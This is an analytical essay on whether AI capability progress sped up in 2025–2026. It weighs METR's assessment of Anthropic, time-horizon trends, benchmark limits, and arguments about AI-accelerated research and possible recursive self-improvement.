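Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored close to the earlier trend. A line fitted to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend, while Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, or less than one month ahead.

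Because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, it did not count as a frontier model and had no effect on the slope ratio. If Anthropic had announced the same two models in the opposite order, Opus 4.7 would have joined the frontier, and Mythos Preview would have followed nine days later with a score about 4.5 points higher. A break set at Opus 4.7 would then have shown progress of about 180 points a year, only because the release order had changed.

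The jump also looked smaller beside other companies' models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, Todd noted that Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos Preview, but that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. On Anthropic's index, it looked like six months of progress in two. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more programming and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps with tools), while the top of Epoch's depended more on mathematics.

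A reader of the essay pointed out a simpler explanation. The outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so both charts used the same data but compared the model with different groups. Mythos Preview was a leap over Anthropic's earlier models but roughly on trend when compared with the best models from any company. That fits Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had been behind on the index and had caught up. The conversion was rough, and Todd had heard that an anchoring mistake at Anthropic made the converted score slightly too high. Correcting that would bring the model even closer to the trend.

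Seven months later, METR put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, close to the lower of the two April ratios. The two figures are fairly comparable because both use AECI and both place the break in autumn 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Both figures are also ratios of slopes, so they would stay the same if a later version of the index stretched the whole scale evenly.

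However, Anthropic's published trend changed between versions. The Mythos Preview system card put the slope up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year, and the Opus 4.7 system card put it at about 13.6, which is 13% lower for a period that had already ended. The close match between 1.86 and 1.9 is therefore partly luck. The match still counts against the 4.28 figure, because METR had another half-year of models to work with.

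### What the next models could reveal

Todd offered four explanations for the jump, which lead to different expectations about later models:

- It was a fluke, in which case later models should fall back to the old line. Todd included catching up under this heading, although a company that has caught up would keep its gain and then advance at the industry's pace.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months, so later large models should stay above the old line without climbing faster than before.
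- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting their own errors. Each further doubling would then come more easily, and the line should keep getting steeper.
- AI tools had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress was now three times as fast. The line should then stay steep, and might steepen further as the tools improved.

Todd thought a fluke and the increase in compute were the most plausible explanations, and that a single model should barely change anyone's best guess about the trend. Opus 4.7's result fits both explanations. If Mythos Preview was above the line because of its size, a smaller model released the same month should have been near the line, as Opus 4.7 was. The result is weaker evidence against an effect from AI tools, because Anthropic would have had little time to use Mythos Preview to build a model that came out nine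 days later.

Todd suggested watching the 80% time horizon of Mythos Preview over the following three months, and whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on ECI. Todd's list also included better estimates of uplift, Anthropic's revenue and compute prices. If Anthropic's index was right, Todd expected an 80% horizon of about six hours. The 50% horizon would be about 40 hours, longer than METR's longest task, which was 30 hours.

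The 80% horizon is easier to measure than the 50% horizon because it depends on shorter tasks, but it is not an independent check, since both come from the same fitted curve. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model improved on very hard tasks. According to a separate METR note (2026) on its modelling choices, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. That is one doubling, or about four months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the choice of curve alone could create or hide most of the jump that Todd was looking for.

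Watching the next big releases was the better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. METR estimates that AECI rose faster after October 2025 than before. But in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days (3.6 months). That is between the doubling times of 131 and 89 days that METR had published in January, before Mythos Preview existed. The horizon data show the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continuing, with little sign of further acceleration.

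### How soon a real acceleration becomes visible

In their work on ECI, Ho and colleagues ran two tests of how well the method handles a change of pace. In the first, they fitted a straight line to the frontier scores up to September 2024 and used it to predict the following year. They chose that date, just before the first reasoning models appeared, to make the test as unfavourable as possible. Every model that set a record in the following year was a reasoning model, yet the predictions were only slightly too low. The error was larger when they included the sparser data from before 2023.

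This result supports extrapolating a trend for a year, but it also suggests that a new trend is hard to spot quickly. The paper estimates that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on its scale. Three months after such a change, the frontier is only about 0.08 units higher than it would otherwise have been, which is less than the 0.14-unit gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, released less than four months apart.

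In the second test, Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which the pace suddenly doubled. A typical run had 600 imaginary models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores near the floor or ceiling. They then fitted their index to the remaining scores, used software to find the most likely break date, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

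With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two or three months if all the models sped up. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

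The simulation detected a change of pace in two or three months, but it had 600 models over ten years, or 15 every three months, all with known benchmark results. Anthropic's trend had only eight models in total before Mythos Preview, and only one after the latest break. The simulation therefore supports quick detection from a broad set of models, but not from one company's latest release.

The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the window. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report one when it had happened as when it hadn't. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The method can also miss real accelerations.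 On the real data it found the 2024 break, but it put the new slope at 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the twofold threshold used in the simulations, so the break would not have counted there.

The full record doesn't settle the shape of the curve either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four different growth curves to the results from METR's revised tasks. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, and their predicted probabilities matched the outcomes about equally closely, but their forecasts differed greatly. A steady exponential and a curve that is starting to bend upward can look alike for years and then separate quickly.

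### Why the slope is firmer than the points

The measurements are better at showing how fast the frontier has risen over several years. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis demonstrates this most clearly. METR treats its human task times as exact, which ignores the people who failed, the small number of attempts on some tasks, and the guesswork in the times it estimated. ErnestScribbler accounted for these uncertainties when calculating the horizons and the doubling time.

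Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the length of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Each of these changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%.

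Errors change the slope of the trend only if they grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks, a possibility the public data could not rule out. In that case, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures. If a task listed at 16 hours really took 32, while the times for one-hour tasks were correct, the rise from one hour to 16 that METR counts as four doublings would be five, and a doubling time of 131 days would fall to 105.

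Comparisons between different sets of tasks can go wrong in the same way. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. Because the two estimates come from different tests, a line between them mostly reflects the change of tasks. That line would imply that the frontier was doubling every eight months and that progress had slowed to below its historical rate, while METR's own trend estimate was a doubling every 3.6 months.

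Progress can also be easier in some parts of a single test than in others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a method that allowed a curved relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. They found that between two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

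Frontier models crossed most of that flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes. Part of the apparent acceleration of 2024 may therefore come from the scale. The scale does not explain the fast pace since then, because difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the chart's overall exponential growth.

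### The cost of waiting for certainty

All of this supports waiting for more data, but waiting is risky when the thing being measured grows exponentially. Confirming from quarterly releases that the pace has doubled takes about a year, and at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons grow tenfold in that time. By then, anyone who needed to prepare for the faster pace would have lost much of the time to do so. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues for urgency after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation might put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

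Early signals have sometimes been right, too. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to about four during 2024. They had only six data points for that period, so a cautious reader could fairly have called the change noise. In August 2025, Greenblatt's figure of 185 days for 2024 still suggested only a slight speed-up. Five months later, METR's estimate from its revised tasks was less than half that for models since 2024. The new tasks account for some of the difference, but the suspicion that progress had sped up still held up better than the doubts about it.

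Cotra also had reason to raise the forecast for the end of 2026 before the measurements were precise. By March, agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game, work that would take people weeks or months, so the case for a higher forecast did not depend only on METR's 12-hour estimate. In November, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, already above Cotra's January median of 24. It is harder to tell whether the new guess of more than 100 hours was right, because it referred to the older kind of task and METR's suite could no longer measure horizons that long.

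Early readings have been more reliable about the direction of a change in pace than about its size. People who suspected an acceleration in 2024 were right, as were those who suspected one in April 2026, at least for Anthropic's models. But the largest figure available that April was more than twice the later estimate. A government deciding whether to fund better tests can act on a suspicion, because a false alarm would do little harm, but a forecaster who moves a median date from 2032 to 2028 needs to know the size of the change.

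Some of the case for urgency doesn't depend on a change of pace. Nguyen and Fithian cite a comparison between METR's chart and the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but note that carbon dioxide is measured directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate. The Keeling Curve was cause for worry even without evidence that it had recently steepened. Todd reasoned similarly in spring 2026, estimating that existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two.

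## What makes progress speed up, and whether it lasts

How much a real acceleration shortens AI timelines depends on its cause. One unusually large model gives a one-off jump. A productive new training method may speed up progress for a year or two, until companies have used up the easy gains. If AI tools are speeding up the researchers who build the next AI, the faster pace could last or even keep rising.

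A hypothetical example shows how long it takes to tell these causes apart. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, about the pace of Anthropic's AECI before its recent break, but has risen at twice that pace for the past three months. If the cause was a one-off jump, the old pace now returns. If it was a temporary boost, the doubled pace lasts for a year. If the speed-up is self-reinforcing, each quarter's gain is 20% larger than the one before.

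| Cause | Points gained after 3 months | Points gained after 18 months | Points a year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 3.75 | 22.5 | 15 |
| One-off jump | 7.5 | 26 | 15 |
| Boost that lasts a year | 7.5 | 37.5 | 15 |
| Self-feeding speed-up | 7.5 | 74 | 75 |

After three months, nobody could tell the speed-ups apart. After 18 months, the company is three months ahead of the old trend with the jump, a year ahead with the boost, and about three and a half years ahead with the feedback.

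The jump is the easiest to recognise, because the line soon returns to its old slope. The boost and the feedback are only 1.5 points apart after six months, which is less than the error on most scores. The gap grows to ten points after a year, but only because the example assumes strong feedback. If each quarter's gain were 5% larger than the last, the gap after a year would be about two points.

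### Jumps, and why they end

The April 2026 score of Claude Mythos Preview had at least two plausible one-off causes. Anthropic credited human research but withheld the details as too sensitive. In interviews with Anthropic, the people involved confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, named increased training compute as another likely factor, as Todd had.

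Larger training runs and new discoveries raise the long-run rate of progress only if they happen more often than before. Companies were already enlarging their training runs and making discoveries while the old trend held, so that trend reflects the usual rate of both. A single exceptional discovery raises performance above the old trend but doesn't make later progress faster.

Catching up with a rival also produces a jump, though a more gradual one. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have shown to work and improve faster than the leader until it reaches the same level. On a chart of only that company's models, a year of catching up looks like accelerating progress.

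### The boost from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning drove the best-documented acceleration before 2026, the faster progress of reasoning models since September 2024. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which bends upward ever more steeply. It compared how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit, and concluded that reasoning models had brought both a one-off jump and a steeper trend.

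*METR Time Horizons* guessed that this boost would run out by 2027 because of how companies had funded it. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so a company could multiply it many times over without a much larger budget. Once the share is large, multiplying it further requires a much larger budget.

Suppose a company's total training compute triples every year, while its compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. If reinforcement learning starts at 3% of the total, it reaches 10% after one year and 33% after two. A third year at the same rate would take 111%, which is impossible. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total, so its growth drops from tenfold a year to threefold. Models would keep improving, but at a pace closer to the old one.

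The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the date it gives for a slowdown depends on the starting share and on how much companies gain from each tenfold increase, and companies publish neither figure. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in METR's data, which showed time horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Either companies still had room to expand reinforcement learning, or something else had begun to take its place.

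### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI has become that replacement comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

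The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact any non-public information. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose when a redaction mattered. The redactions covered most of the best evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

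Bot Mutiny also reports two problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old pace. They based this on the redacted evidence as well as the 1.9-fold speed-up in AECI.

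The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration.

The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline, and Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its index was rising 15 points a year then and 28.5 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If a more typical earlier pace would have been 18 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.6.

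In AP's (2026) description of the finding, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, since it concerns tasks with clear instructions and checkable results.

METR's figure was also close to a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

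Anthropic's rules also set a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed this threshold, without having taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted material. The case would be weaker if the baseline were a slow period, because the rules call for a comparison with the fastest earlier pace.

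A speed-up this large surprised many people. In METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that AI research would triple the pace of progress by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Why METR ruled out training compute

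Training compute could explain the speedup only if Anthropic's compute had started growing faster. It was already growing before October 2025, and that growth helped produce the earlier pace. METR could check this directly because it had Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, and it was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

This finding doesn't rule out one unusually large model. Compute could grow at its normal rate over two years while a company used more of it on one model and less on the next. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspected something like this because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out days later. If research advances alone had made Mythos Preview so good, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic had used too little compute to train it.

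Excluding training compute, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the 80% subjective and substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses the lack of decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the cause. In a comment that dprkay quotes, one researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic had redacted. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

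The 80% applies only to October 2026. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025, and that AI now sustains most of the acceleration. The AI still mostly helps people do research. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

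### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress, Cotra argues, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. Suppose compute and methods had each contributed one unit of progress per year. To double the total to four units while compute still supplies one, methods must supply three, so better methods must arrive three times as fast. If methods had contributed more than compute to begin with, the factor would be smaller, and Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

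Second, finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. If only the researchers speed up, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour from them. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that after several months of this, researchers need to be working about ten times as fast.

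A reader who finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers are ten times as productive should attribute less of the acceleration to AI. Cotra finds the figure credible, partly because it is close to the staff's own informal estimates.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a way to get the same acceleration from less help. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for the tests. This compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli borrows an equation from Greenblatt:

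software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute for experiments grows by the same factor as labour, doubling both is enough. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

Whether that share is right depends on what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it worthwhile, AI is still the ultimate cause of both parts. But the distinction matters for how long the speed-up lasts. A company can copy a software tool as often as it likes, while running more experiments takes more chips, electricity and money. The more the acceleration depends on compute for experiments, the sooner a compute shortage could slow progress.

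### One doubling each

A simpler explanation doesn't involve AI researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, breaks down the frontier on Epoch's index by company in a comment added after METR's assessment. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast, overtook everyone else's, and so became the frontier. Anthropic's models didn't speed up this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also suddenly doubled. For both companies, progress was roughly linear before and after the change. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their respective speedups, so it was also faster afterwards and caught up.

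On this reading, two companies each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice and ending up four times as fast. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore questions whether the second doubling needs a new explanation, since Anthropic could have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

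Epoch AI's data are consistent with Anthropic having started late on reasoning models. Anthropic set records among models without reasoning training in June and October 2024, so it was still leading with the older kind of model when OpenAI moved to the new kind. METR's estimate for all developers together, 1.4 rather than 1.9, is also consistent with a late start, because catching up steepens one company's trend line more than the industry's. Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. Frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026, while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total had increased.

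The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break, so late adoption could explain the timing only if Anthropic took longer to use the method on a large scale. That is possible, but the compute figures that would settle it are not public.

A delayed boost from reinforcement learning also can't explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, because pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. The faster fall suggests that something new was happening at a frontier company that year, but it doesn't show that AI researchers were the reason, and it concerns OpenAI, not Anthropic.

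METR's account is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began, but they disagree about what has kept it going. A doubled slope is about as likely under late reinforcement learning as under AI assistance, so on its own it does little to show which is responsible. Evidence that could distinguish the two explanations would have to come from inside Anthropic, which redacted METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance.

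### A jump and a smaller change of slope

dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways, to see what the same scores looked like without METR's trend lines. One version follows Anthropic's largest models, first Opus and then Mythos. The scores fit well with a substantial jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards 1.63 times as steep as before. Another version delays the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and then to train the next one with it. The later slope is then 1.69 times the earlier one.

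A one-time jump alone is harder to defend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa describes METR's view more cautiously, saying that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. dprkay agrees that METR answered the claim that there was only a jump, but not the claim that a jump was combined with a smaller acceleration.

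The two descriptions lead to somewhat different forecasts. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, speeding up by a factor of 1.9 gives 28.5 points a year, and a factor of 1.63 gives about 24.5. A forecaster who mistakes part of a one-time jump for a faster pace will overestimate each later year's gain by about four points, or three months of progress at the old pace. However, a curve that allows both a jump and a change in slope will fit a small number of scores well even if the jump isn't real.

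Anthropic's smaller models may also be catching up with its larger ones. On dprkay's charts, the recent Opus models improve by almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. The two rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. dprkay suggests that Anthropic is using Mythos to help train Opus, which would let the smaller models improve quickly for a while.

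dprkay still didn't reject METR's estimate. dprkay's best guess was that Anthropic had progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and had only recently reached double. If so, the speedup is growing, as it would if AI were speeding up research. But dprkay cautioned that the pattern might be noise, and that reinforcement learning may already take up so much of training compute that its share can't double again.

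### Google DeepMind's steadier line

If AI assistance speeds up research wherever companies use it heavily, the effect should appear outside Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

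In an interview the following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

The statements can both be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep progressing at the same rate. AI could supply much of that effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without speeding up progress. AI's help may also have grown quickly in the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October statement is better evidence about pace because it refers to a measured index. It shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without progressing noticeably faster, so a high share of AI-written code is weak evidence for the acceleration that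 short timelines require.

### Nearer automation and a self-sustaining explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that could follow if METR is right about Anthropic. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all the work of AI research. The second is that, once it can, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of compute. Davidson thought METR's findings were strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second. Automation looks nearer because AI was already better at research than Davidson had realised and was improving faster.

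Each improvement in AI can help researchers build the next one, but it also makes the next one harder to find. An explosion therefore requires research effort to grow faster than the work needed for each step. Suppose each step takes 50% more work than the last. If each step also raises research effort by 30%, each takes about 15% longer than the one before, and after ten steps progress is four times slower, even with AI's help. If each step instead raises effort by 60%, each takes about 6% less time than the one before, and after ten steps progress is almost twice as fast.

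Davidson divides the feedback into links and asks how METR's findings bear on each:

- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate rise in capability seems to have produced a large rise in useful labour, so this link is much stronger than Davidson had thought.
- **From more labour to more research.** Some economists expect a shortage of compute for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. A doubling of the pace with no faster growth in compute would refute the strong form of that view, though the shortage could still bite later. Some methods may also work only at larger scales of training, which extra labour can't supply.
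- **From more research to better models.** Reinforcement learning made progress easier for reasons unrelated to AI labour, so this link looks slightly stronger too.

Davidson argues that if someone accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI labour was the reason, they should conclude that research yields more than they had thought.

Tadepalli's argument, which appeared about two weeks later, weakens Davidson's second link. Davidson assumed that only labour had sped up. If Anthropic also bought much more compute for experiments, we can no longer use the doubling to test what labour can do without that extra compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

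Davidson concluded that an explosion might or might not happen, and was less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, though progress need not keep accelerating after that.

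## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real research work

Even a lasting speed-up in benchmark progress brings automated research closer only if models also get better at research itself. Benchmark scores can improve more than research ability does, because tasks whose answers a computer can check are convenient both for testing models and for training them.

METR's suite of 228 tasks shows why testers want automatic marking. Each model attempts each task about eight times, making about 1,800 attempts in all. If a person took half an hour to mark each one, marking a single model would take about 900 hours. A program can do it at almost no cost, but only if the task has a clear specification and a recognisable right answer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that this requirement steers benchmarks toward well-defined tasks and away from messy ones, even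 within computer science.

Reinforcement learning requires far more grading than testing does, because every practice attempt has to be graded. Grading a bug fix takes almost no effort if the bug comes with a test, but judging the choice of a research direction may take a year, and researchers may still disagree about it. Companies have therefore trained hardest on programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work with harder-to-check answers.

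A company could therefore double its rate of improvement on benchmarks without its models improving any faster at anything else. But a model that learns to plan, notice its mistakes and try another approach while fixing bugs may also do so when designing an experiment. By late 2026, several groups had data on how much carries over.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 extended its tests in the two ways critics had asked for. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and by that February the best models were close to exhausting even the enlarged suite. The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as open-ended tasks that a program can't mark.

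METR has to rely on estimates for long tasks because timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The 27-hour horizons and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported come from the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, describes the new level as about a working week, though a working week is usually longer than 27 hours. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on coding and optimisation, which earlier models did not do on long tasks. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an older comparison on research-engineering problems.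 AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

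Both tasks are closer to AI research than they may sound. Someone who designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how a model might pass without having the ability being tested. Scoring arguments tests judgement, and reinforcement learning lacks a reliable judge outside programming and mathematics. If models could score such work as well as people do, companies could use them to train other models on it. Until they can, work that relies heavily on judgement will remain harder to train for.

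These results show a low level of ability, which doesn't imply slow improvement. On evaluation design, METR puts Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is compatible with nobody finding the designs useful if the bar is lower than the standard for actual use, though Faisal says no model clears the bar at all. Either way, nobody can convert a change in verbal grade into a number of doublings. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

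### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, automatic tests check only part of what makes an answer good. SWE-bench gives a model a reported problem in an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, whether they would accept fixes that had passed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that the maintainers rejected about half, for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so not all of those rejections reflect a weakness of AI.

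Halving a model's success rate can cut its time horizon by much more than half. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks of a certain length. On the gentle S-curve from earlier sections (β = 1), the horizon equals the task length multiplied by the odds of success. The odds here are 4 to 1, so the horizon is four times the task length. If maintainers accept only half of the passing fixes, the success rate drops to 40% and the implied horizon falls to two-thirds of the task length. That is a sixfold cut, equivalent to about nine months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

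If maintainers accept a larger share of the test-passing fixes from newer models, the nine-month delay may shrink. If they keep rejecting half of those fixes, no model could get above 50%, and the time horizon for acceptable code would stop growing however well models did on the tests. We can't tell from a single rejection rate which will happen.

Models may also have passed some SWE-bench tasks because they had memorised parts of the projects. Margondai and colleagues cite work in which models named the faulty file from the description of the problem alone, and did so far more often in SWE-bench's projects than in others.

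### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

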